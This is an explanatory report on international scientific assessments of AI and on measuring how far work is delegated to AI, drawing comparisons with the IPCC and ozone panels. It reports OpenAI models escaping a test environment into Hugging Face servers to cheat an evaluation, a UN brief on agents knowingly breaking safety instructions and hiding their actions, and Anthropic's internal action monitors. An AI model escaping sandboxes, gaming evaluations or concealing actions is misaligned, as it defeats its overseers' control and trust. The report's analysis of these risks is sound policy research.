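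## What scientific assessments of AI already exist?

Two international groups of scientists already assess AI research for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in 2023. The other is a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Like the IPCC, both report regularly on what the research supports, but governments don't have to approve their text. So far they have looked more closely at how AI systems might escape human control than at how people might give them control.

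Stanford University started a scheduled review of AI before governments did. Its AI100 project convenes a panel every five years, and the third report came out on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). AI100 has kept to its schedule since 2016, but no government has to respond to its reports.

### The International AI Safety Report

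In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries attending agreed to support a shared report on the science. Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The research was moving too fast for a yearly report, so the team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

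More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. These advisers could criticise a draft, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry.

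The full editions appeared shortly before the international AI summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. No treaty sets the dates, so the series will continue only as long as governments want it and somebody pays for it.

### The UN panel

In 2024 UN members promised an independent scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital policy. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations. The resolution also provides for a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel must present its annual report.

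The Secretary-General proposed 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The Associated Press reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against. Members serve for three years as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

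Governments disagreed about how closely they should be involved in the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a group of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. In the 1980s, by contrast, the American government wanted officials closely involved in assessing climate science.

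Nearly everyone agreed that technology companies should have no influence over the panel, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The resolution also did not specify how the panel's rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest, would be set. The IPCC's member governments set such rules together.

The United Nations panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. By then its members had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They left wider consultation with outside experts for later, whereas IPCC authors deal with tens of thousands of outside comments before they publish.

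The report contains some small errors that outside reviewers might have caught. In the summary, the panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940 and the claim is only about the United States. Two entries in the reference list give different authors and titles for the same web address. These errors don't affect the main findings, and the IPCC's Himalayan glacier error shows that review doesn't catch everything.

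The panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to United Nations (2026). The resolution excludes military uses, so the panel can't assess how armies delegate decisions to AI.

### A brief prompted by an incident

Between annual reports, the panel can publish thematic briefs. Oweke notes that these go through less scientific scrutiny. In July the panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and AI rules, among other things. But the first one, released on 21 September, was about an incident.

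In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Infobae reports that the models were trying to cheat in an evaluation. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

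*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations press release for the brief, describes how the panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that people would stay in control.

The panel reacted within about two months, far faster than the IPCC could have. But it is a small group of people with other jobs, and each urgent brief leaves them less time for subjects such as people's growing reliance on AI, where no incident will prompt a request for one.

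### How they compare with the climate and ozone panels

| | Who chooses the authors? | Do governments approve the text? | How do authors express uncertainty? | Must a decision follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its elected scientists, mostly from government nominations | Yes, the summary line by line | Fixed terms for confidence and probability | No |
| Ozone science panel | Its co-chairs | No | Ranges, levels of confidence and recovery dates | Governments must review their controls, but need not change them |
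| International AI Safety Report | The chair and his team | No, but their nominees advise | Ordinary prose and lists of gaps in the evidence | No |
| UN AI panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No | Ordinary prose and a chapter on gaps in the evidence | No, but governments hear the findings at the Global Dialogue |

The Assembly appoints the UN panel's members, who write the report themselves. It therefore chooses the writers, which IPCC governments don't do directly, but it has no say over what they write.

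Without fixed terms, readers can't easily compare one finding with another. In its preliminary report, the panel calls the evidence on whether AI rules work "thin", the evidence on human autonomy "still emerging" and the route from individual to social effects "poorly understood". Readers can't tell which of these is the most uncertain. Under the IPCC's scheme, the panel would have to rate the amount of evidence and the agreement separately, which would distinguish questions where studies disagree from questions with few studies. On jobs, for example, the panel cites both a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young Americans in exposed occupations and a Danish study that found almost no effect, while there are few studies on the long-term effects of relying on AI.

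The members also declare only a "broad consensus", and none of them has to endorse every point. This let 40 people finish a report in four months. But they don't mark the points on which they disagreed, although documenting scientific disagreement is part of their mandate.

The two AI assessments are not fully independent. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran sit on the panel and are listed as contributors to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report as evidence, including for the warning that governments may have to act before the evidence is complete. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker support for a finding than agreement between separate groups would be.

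Neither report obliges governments to do anything. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for comparable safety assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He also asked governments to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments can ignore the request, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

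### Findings on reliance and loss of control

The first Safety Report, in 2025, distinguished two ways of losing control. In "active" scenarios, AI systems undermine human control. In "passive" scenarios, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop checking the results, because the systems are too complex or because everyone trusts them. Passive loss of control is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by gradual disempowerment, but most of the report's chapter on loss of control is about the active kind.

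The 2026 edition judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control, though they were getting better at working on their own. A separate section on human autonomy cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and make people accept a system's answers without enough scrutiny. The contributors include people on both sides of the argument over gradual disempowerment, among them Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper on it, and Tom Davidson, who has criticised the hypothesis.

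The UN panel's preliminary report does not mention gradual disempowerment by name. Its findings on loss of control are mostly about agents that break their instructions. The panel says that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain freedom to act, but gives no probability and cites no study for this. It also says that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are underdeveloped, citing a theoretical paper from 2015. The claim may well be true, but a 2015 paper is weak evidence about methods in 2026.

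The panel's criticism of human oversight is more relevant to gradual delegation. Companies and governments often promise to keep a person involved in AI decisions, but nobody has made that promise measurable. The panel wants concrete expectations about when people should intervene, whether they can reverse a decision and who is accountable. It also points out that adding a human reviewer to every step does not automatically improve the result. An office can therefore keep people in its procedures while those people lose influence over its decisions.

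The panel's evidence about reliance comes mostly from studies of individuals. In an experiment in Türkiye, nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with or without AI. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and those who used a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better. On a later test, the chatbot group did worse than expected from their practice, which suggests that they had learned less than they thought. The tutoring system reduced this harm. The panel also cites a study of doctors who may have lost skill after using AI in colonoscopies. Both studies concern particular skills, so they can't show whether a whole society is losing the ability to govern itself.

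The report also describes how a government that relies on foreign models and data centres may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. The panel reports that most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Such dependence is closer to the hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues because it involves institutions, but the panel treats it as inequality between countries. People somewhere may still be in charge when one country depends on another's companies.

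The United Nations panel acknowledges that existing studies capture snapshots, such as documented harms and product usage figures, but "not the cumulative trajectory". A slow harm can't be assessed properly without that trajectory. The IPCC had decades of temperature and carbon dioxide measurements when it began, but the panel has no comparable record of how much control people have handed over to AI.

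AI100's third report also describes two experiments, according to Infobae. In one, from 2025, the share of people who behaved honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12% when they could delegate a task to an AI system by giving it a general goal, such as making more money. Delegation may therefore make people feel less responsible, even when they still choose the goal. In the other experiment, people who heard that AI was replacing jobs took less part in politics. If that effect lasts outside the experiment, people could lose political influence partly because they stop using it, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But people in the first experiment still got what they wanted from the AI, so that result shows little loss of control.

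Guterres has made bolder claims about lost influence than the scientists have. At the launch of the preliminary report, he said that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome, according to UN News' *'The science is here'*. In Barbados he called the change the biggest transfer of power in human history, from governments to a few companies and people. That is closer to Davidson's main worry, that a few people will hold most of the power, than to the idea that humans as a whole will lose it.

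### Should there be an IPCC for AI?

Before the UN panel was created, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compared several kinds of institution, including a commission that would build scientific consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The paper described two obstacles. There was still little research for the commission to assess, so it might have to encourage new work. Governments might also politicise it, especially if it included as many countries as possible to gain authority.

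Later that year Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran an AI company, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others published *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety*. Their panel would regularly evaluate AI's capabilities and risks without doing new research. They argued that governments needed a trusted account of the facts before they could agree on rules. Some supporters' industry backgrounds are a reason for caution, because a company may prefer a panel that studies risks to a regulator that can stop a product.

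Pouget, Dennis and co-authors, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), doubted that one body could do everything. They thought the UN could produce a broad assessment involving every country, while a smaller group led by scientists could report more often on the risks of the most advanced systems. The UN assessment would have more legitimacy, but the smaller group would be quicker. Governments now have roughly this arrangement. Having two assessments could also help one survive if governments blocked or stopped funding the other, but they are less useful as a check on each other's errors because some of the same people work on both.

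The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects to using the IPCC as a model. It argues that such a panel would become political, pay more attention to alarming scenarios than to benefits, and give governments an official consensus to justify harmful rules. The climate record gives this argument only limited support. Past projections of warming have not been systematically too high, and governments have tried to soften the IPCC's summaries more often than to strengthen them.

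The objection is stronger for AI because scientists could check climate projections against decades of measurements, but they mostly can't check forecasts about advanced AI yet. The choice of experts therefore matters more, and Bengio, who leads both efforts, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the technology. The UN panel's mandate covers opportunities as well as risks, and some members reject frightening language. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the panel, said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio said scientists must separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. But Barral's employer sells AI, so the panel may have biases in both directions.

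The Council on Foreign Relations worries instead that policymakers won't use the findings of a panel too far removed from governments. The IPCC soon superseded the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which had no duty to report to governments.

The UN panel is in a stronger position than that group was, because the General Assembly gave it a mandate and requires it to report every year. But the United States, home to most of the companies whose systems the panel assesses, voted against appointing its members. The panel also can't make those companies hand over internal data, and it complains that developers largely design their own safety tests and choose which results to share. Government involvement would not solve that problem unless governments were also willing to make companies disclose more.

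### No agreed way to estimate the risk

Even an independent and widely trusted panel needs methods for judging how likely a harm is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on how to model AI risks. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods but does not define them.

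In the nuclear industry, engineers often use a fault tree. They start with a particular disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, and work backwards to the smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a pump fails 1% of the time and its backup 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both happen together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

But the two pumps may share a power supply. If the backup fails half the time when the main pump does, the probability is

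0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

The second result is 25 times higher, although the main pump is no less reliable. Researchers can represent such dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each event to those that affect its probability. Jackson and colleagues compare a proposal that uses such a network with one that estimates the risk of particular scenarios. Both approaches need probabilities that experts find hard to estimate, and AI systems can fail in ways nobody listed beforehand.

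For gradual delegation, it is hard even to choose the top event of the fault tree, because no single event corresponds to a core meltdown. Researchers could choose a specific failure, such as a government becoming unable to collect taxes without one company's model, and estimate the steps that would lead to it. But they would still miss losses of influence that never end in a recognisable failure.

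Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to some forms of loss of control. They leave out the displacement of workers, which is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but think some of their own questions may apply to it.

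## Could delegation to AI be measured as gases are?

Researchers noticed the illegal production of CFC-11 by measuring the air at remote stations, without seeing any company's accounts. Four conditions made this possible:

- A common unit: a tonne of CFC-11 is the same wherever it comes from, and ozone depletion potential converts other gases into it.
- A shared medium: the air carries everyone's emissions to the same few stations.
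- A known link from cause to harm: chemists know how chlorine destroys ozone and roughly how much a given amount will destroy.
- An agreed baseline: governments measure recovery against 1980, and they agree that more CFC-11 is worse.

Delegation to AI does not fully meet any of these conditions. Companies and governments do publish figures on it, and three of their data series illustrate the difficulties of measuring it.

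### Three series and what they count

| Series | Values | What it counts | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Under 1% (February 2026), 26% (August 2026) | AI research work at Anthropic that its Claude models "lead" | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater |
| Google's code share | Over 25% (October 2024), 50% (autumn 2025), 75% (2026) | New code that AI generates and engineers approve | Google |
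| US Census Bureau's survey | About 18% (November 2025), 22% (July 2026) | Firms that say they use AI | The Bureau, from firms' answers |

Anthropic introduced its index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with 26% at AL4 and none at AL5.

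To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. A Claude rater could easily share the blind spots of the Claude that did the work.

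The index can also jump after a small change, because it counts only tasks above a cut-off. Suppose a task counts as "led" once AI does 80% of it, and AI's part rises from 78% to 82% on 26 of 100 equal-sized tasks. The index goes from 0 to 26%, although AI's share of the total work has risen by only about one percentage point. The real increase was probably less an artifact of the cut-off than this one, but the index alone can't confirm that.

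*Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024) reported the first figure in Google's series, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives the later ones. The Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai describes the 75% as AI-generated code that engineers have approved. An engineer who accepts a suggested line adds to the figure, and so does one who approves a whole program that an agent wrote overnight, although the second has delegated far more.

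AI's share of code can rise even if nobody hands over any existing work. If engineers keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 300 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 75%. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where engineers were shipping about eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026. The Decoder describes the real productivity gain as unclear.

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms whether they use AI. It used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, but in late 2025 it widened the question to any business function. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only for its advertising could now answer yes, so the new figures can't be compared with the old ones. Climate scientists can recalculate an old temperature average with a new method because they still have the readings, but the Bureau can't recalculate its old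 figures to match the new question because it didn't ask firms about those other uses at the time.

A yes-or-no question about AI use also misses most changes after a firm first answers yes. A firm that starts by using AI to draft emails and three years later lets it run the accounts is counted the same way in both years.

### Why the figures cannot be added up

The three latest percentages are shares of tasks, of code and of firms, so their average of 41% is meaningless. They also overlap, since code that Claude writes for Anthropic's researchers is part of Anthropic's index and also gives the company reason to call itself an AI user.

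The ozone panels can add up dozens of gases because scientists can estimate how much ozone each one destroys compared with the same mass of a reference gas, CFC-11. No experiment could establish how many advertising emails written by AI equal one decision by AI to refuse asylum. Any weights would express a view about which decisions matter, and governments would have as much reason to fight over them as over the wording of an IPCC summary.

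Hours of work might serve as a common unit. An economist could estimate how long people would have needed to do the work AI now does, and add up the hours across firms. This would be a fair measure of labour, which is central to the argument about gradual disempowerment, but a poor measure of control. A judge may decide on bail in ten minutes, while a programmer may spend ten weeks on a shopping website. Giving the bail decision to a machine transfers much more power over other people than giving it the website, but would add far less to the total.

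Two careful descriptions of the same company can give readers different ideas of how much its researchers have handed over to AI. Anthropic rated a quarter of its AI research as led by Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. It found that people remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two accounts are compatible, because a person still supervises at AL4.

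### Helping a person or acting alone

Anthropic's data on its customers separate "augmentation", in which a person and Claude work on something together, from "automation", in which Claude does it directly. In the first edition, 57% of use was augmentation and 43% was automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Automation had overtaken augmentation by the September 2025 edition. Anthropic reported that augmentation was ahead again in the November 2025 data for Claude.ai, its chat service, and secondary summaries give the split as 52% to 45%.

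These figures show automation on the chat service rising during 2025 and then falling. The fall may have occurred because people who want Claude to finish a job alone moved to tools designed for that purpose, such as the programming agent Claude Code. This is a simpler explanation than people taking back some of the work they had handed over, and it could be true even if total delegation had grown.

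The categories are also hard to apply. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that the distinction between delegating a task fully and passing it back and forth was still "subtle and emerging". The conversation doesn't record what the person understood, so a long exchange looks like collaboration even if the person approved every suggestion without reading it, and a single instruction looks like full delegation even if an expert wrote it and checked the answer thoroughly.

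### Who can check the numbers?

A factory can't keep the CFC-11 it emits out of air samples, but the evidence of delegation to AI is mainly in company records. Only Google's staff can check Google's figure, so outsiders have to take it on trust. The Census Bureau is independent of the firms it surveys and publishes its questions, but it relies on the answers those firms choose to give.

No company can measure all AI use either. Anthropic compares each country's use of Claude with the size of its working-age population. Singapore's use is 4.6 times what its population would predict, and India's is 0.27 times. Some of the difference reflects income, but Anthropic cannot tell from these data how much Indians use other companies' models.

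Outsiders can estimate how much electricity data centres consume, which is the nearest equivalent to sampling the air. But they can't tell from electricity use whether a model is making cartoons or assessing benefit claims.

AI agents' contributions to public code can also be counted. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 136.1 million on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and attributed 77% of them to Claude Code. The units vary, because one agent's count consists of proposed changes and another's includes a checkpoint after every instruction. A later edition, Amplifying (2026), describes a more basic problem with labelling. Cursor, a popular programming tool, put its name on almost none of its work before February 2026, but that spring about a million contributions a month carried its name. The count therefore appeared to show a surge in use when mainly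 the labelling had changed. GitHub Copilot has 4.7 million paid seats, but much of its work goes into companies' private code, which outsiders can't see.

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic invited the non-profit to examine data between August and October. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and called that number very uncertain.

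METR measured how fast the models improved, which is only indirect evidence of how much work people had handed over. But its access to internal data let it check the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Infobae adds that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times in one of Anthropic's technical documents because it includes models that the company has not released.

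Other researchers can't repeat METR's work, whereas anybody with the published concentrations and a calculator can redo the basic CFC-11 sum. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, and it will also apply to the next report.

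METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access and accepts free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid automation might attract investors but alarm regulators. An outsider therefore can't assume that the company's figures are too high or too low.

The evidence inside a company can also be weak. In February 2026 Anthropic based its assessment of the risks of automating its research largely on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites the group's own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. By October, staff who used the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company to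 the same degree.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access similar to that of its own risk staff, and let them monitor figures such as its index. This would be more like placing inspectors in a factory than measuring gases from stations in the open air. It could work well at companies that agree to it. The total would omit any company that refused, and no outside measurement would show how much delegation was missing.

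### From delegation to harm

A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, but the effect of delegating a task to AI depends heavily on what people do afterwards. If two hospitals let the same model read the same number of scans, counting scans would not distinguish them, even if radiologists at one studied their disagreements with the model and got better at their work while those at the other stopped looking.

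Anthropic's figures on supervision are similarly hard to interpret. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor examined each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 out of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reached a person. The low rates could mean that the agents mostly behaved well or that the monitors missed things. Finding out which would require an independent way of detecting bad actions. The figures also show that Anthropic has delegated most of the supervision to machines.

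Generalizing from one workplace to a whole society is even less certain, as the UN panel acknowledges. Jackson and colleagues add that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the mistake. They describe one method adapted from nuclear engineering, in which assessors trace possible paths from a system's features to social harm, record every assumption and assign a band of risk instead of an exact probability. This makes the reasoning easier to examine, but it can't replace observations of the harm, and there are hardly any for gradual disempowerment.

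### Is more delegation worse?

Governments can aim for zero CFCs because other chemicals can provide refrigeration and foam. With AI, people often want the delegation itself. The United Nations panel cites radiologists who have detected breast cancer earlier with AI, and research groups where it may have cut the work of screening scientific papers by about 60%. A fall in delegation could therefore mean that patients are waiting longer for a diagnosis.

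Carbon dioxide is a closer comparison to delegation than CFCs are, because most people benefit from burning fuel. But governments can agree that, for the same amount of electricity, less carbon dioxide is better. The equivalent for AI would be keeping the benefit of delegating while avoiding the loss of influence. Nobody has shown how to measure the two separately. Some people, including Tom Davidson, would also dispute that handing over decisions is always a loss.

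Delegation has no natural starting year. Before language models, people already relied on autopilots, credit scores and officials they had never met. A baseline of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would treat that reliance as normal. It would also suggest that people controlled their institutions well in 2022, which many people at the time would have disputed.

### Assessing harms without a single index

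These objections may set too high a standard for AI, because climate and ozone assessors don't have a single index of harm either. In its 2022 report, the IPCC's Working Group II assessed 127 key risks, including risks to coral reefs, food supplies and human health. It judged each risk from its own evidence and attached a level of confidence, without converting coral loss and hunger to a common unit. The ozone treaty's Environmental Effects panel likewise covers very different harms in one report. Experts on AI could do the same for medicine, schools, courts and software, and the UN panel has already arranged its findings by field.

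This reply removes the need to add up all the harms. A reader can learn that doctors' skills are at risk in one field and that there is little evidence in another without knowing the total. The reply also allows for delegation that does good in one place and harm in another.

Each of the two panels studies varied harms that share a single cause, which other scientists measure. AI assessors have no such measure. Working Group II can plot the risk to coral and the risk to harvests against the same scale of global temperature. Authors then judge at what level of warming each risk becomes moderate, high or very high. The Environmental Effects panel can relate both skin cancer and brittle plastic to ultraviolet radiation. This common scale lets readers compare the risks and see what further warming or ozone loss would do to all of them.

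One such scale could be how capable the models are. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's recent models score below 0.8. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but notes that companies can't readily compare scores, because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides up text. Perplexity also covers only the first stage of training. GPT-5.2 scored much the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although OpenAI had greatly improved its models by other means in the meantime.

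A better measure of capability would still not measure delegation. Two countries may have access to the same model, and one may let it decide asylum claims while the other forbids this by law.

Adaptation to climate change is probably the more realistic comparison. It has no common unit, and what works in Bangladesh may be useless in Norway, so assessors have judged it case by case. In the first stocktake they could say that most adaptation was piecemeal, but they could not put a percentage on how far the world had adapted or how much it had improved in five years. A review of delegation could probably be about as precise.

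### Can people take the work back?

The harm from delegation also depends on whether people can reverse it. Cancelling an AI contract helps only if somebody can still do the work. Researchers have begun to test whether people can. Skill is much easier to measure than delegation, because researchers can give people the same test with and without the tool.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared bowel examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find growths. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the tool to direct their attention. But the study was not randomised, and the centres carried out many more examinations in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some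 of the drop.

Randomised experiments have mostly tested learning. In the Turkish school experiment that the UN panel cites, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on the later test than students who had never had one. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found something similar among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

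The two experiments show that people learn less when a machine does the exercise for them, at least over hours or weeks, but not that people lose what they already know. Researchers have studied that question for longer in aviation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, even though many rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that the computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working out what to do next. If this holds for office work, people may stay able to do the routine parts of a job for years while losing the judgement they would need to take it back.

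None of these studies measured how quickly people recover a skill once they resume practising. This matters because a loss that a month's training can repair is only an inconvenience. The studies also concern individuals, but an institution can lose an ability even if none of its members forgets anything.

Suppose an office has 100 people who can do its work by hand, and five retire every year. When it adopts AI, it stops training replacements. After ten years 50 are left. The office then changes its mind and starts a four-year course from which ten people a year will qualify. Five still retire each year, so the number falls to 30 before the first trainees finish, and then grows by five a year:

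- to stop the decline: 4 years
- to get from 30 back to 100: 70 ÷ 5 = 14 years

The office needs 18 years to undo what it did in ten, even though everyone kept their skills until retirement. It also needs enough of the remaining 50 to be willing to teach.

An organisation may face the same problem with work that it never did by hand. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal programming experience could direct it through complex work. Where they can, small firms will get software that they couldn't afford before. Those firms would have no earlier way of working to go back to and nobody on staff who could repair the software. They might still manage by hiring a programmer, as long as other firms had kept training programmers.

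## Which review procedures could carry over to AI?

Several of the climate and ozone procedures don't need a common unit of measurement, which a review of delegation to AI would lack. But they depend on other things, such as a treaty or a set of national promises, and many of these don't exist for AI.

| Procedure | What it could do for AI | What it needs | Does that exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to review on fixed dates | Make someone look for slow harm in years without a scandal | A law that names the reviewer and the questions | In the European Union, for part of the subject |
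| Separate panels for science, effects and alternatives | Find out how people could manage with less AI | Experts from many trades, and governments that put questions to them | No, one UN panel covers everything |
| Adjustment without new ratification | Change limits as fast as models improve | A treaty with limits in it | No, though EU law has a similar power |
| Industry experts under conflict-of-interest rules | Give assessors access to unpublished knowledge | Experts whose employers want different answers | Partly |
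| Collective stocktake, then new national plans | Show what governments have handed over and whether they could take it back | A shared goal and comparable plans | No |

### A fixed date in law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets stricter rules for others it lists as "high-risk". *Article 112* requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the list of banned uses or the list of high-risk ones. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also consider whether the high-risk list should cover new areas of life. Starting in 2029, it must review the whole Act every four years.

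The first yearly review is the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which came out nearly 22 months after the Act took effect. Officials asked national governments for their views, read 547 responses to a public consultation and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that the OECD compiles mostly from news reports. They found a potential gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. Otherwise they mostly thought it too early to change the lists, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

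Amendments that took effect in July 2026 ban such systems from December, according to the National Law Review. The review may have helped, but governments were already negotiating the amendments when it appeared.

The date made officials gather evidence before most of the rules applied, but their method would probably miss a slow harm because they set aside incidents that had caused no damage. When one government asked about AI for personalised learning, the Commission concluded that systems for people studying on their own mostly did not belong on the high-risk list, partly because nobody had reported an incident. But when a student learns less because a chatbot did the exercises, there is no incident to report. Another government suggested covering AI that decides on driving or firearms licences, a clear case of delegating a public decision. The Commission found little evidence of harm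 and promised to keep watching. If the law also required it to ask whether the licensing office could still decide cases without the system, it could compare the answers from year to year.

### A panel on alternatives

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggested the ozone science panel as one possible model for an AI body. The UN's AI panel instead covers seven areas in a single report, from AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). None of its members has the job of advising on alternatives, as the ozone treaty's technology panel does.

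For AI, such a panel could study how long a tax office would need to return to working by hand, what it costs to keep some staff practised at doing so, and whether another company's model could take over. Hospital managers and software engineers could answer these questions better than most AI researchers. They could begin without a treaty or a measure of how much work has been delegated to AI in total.

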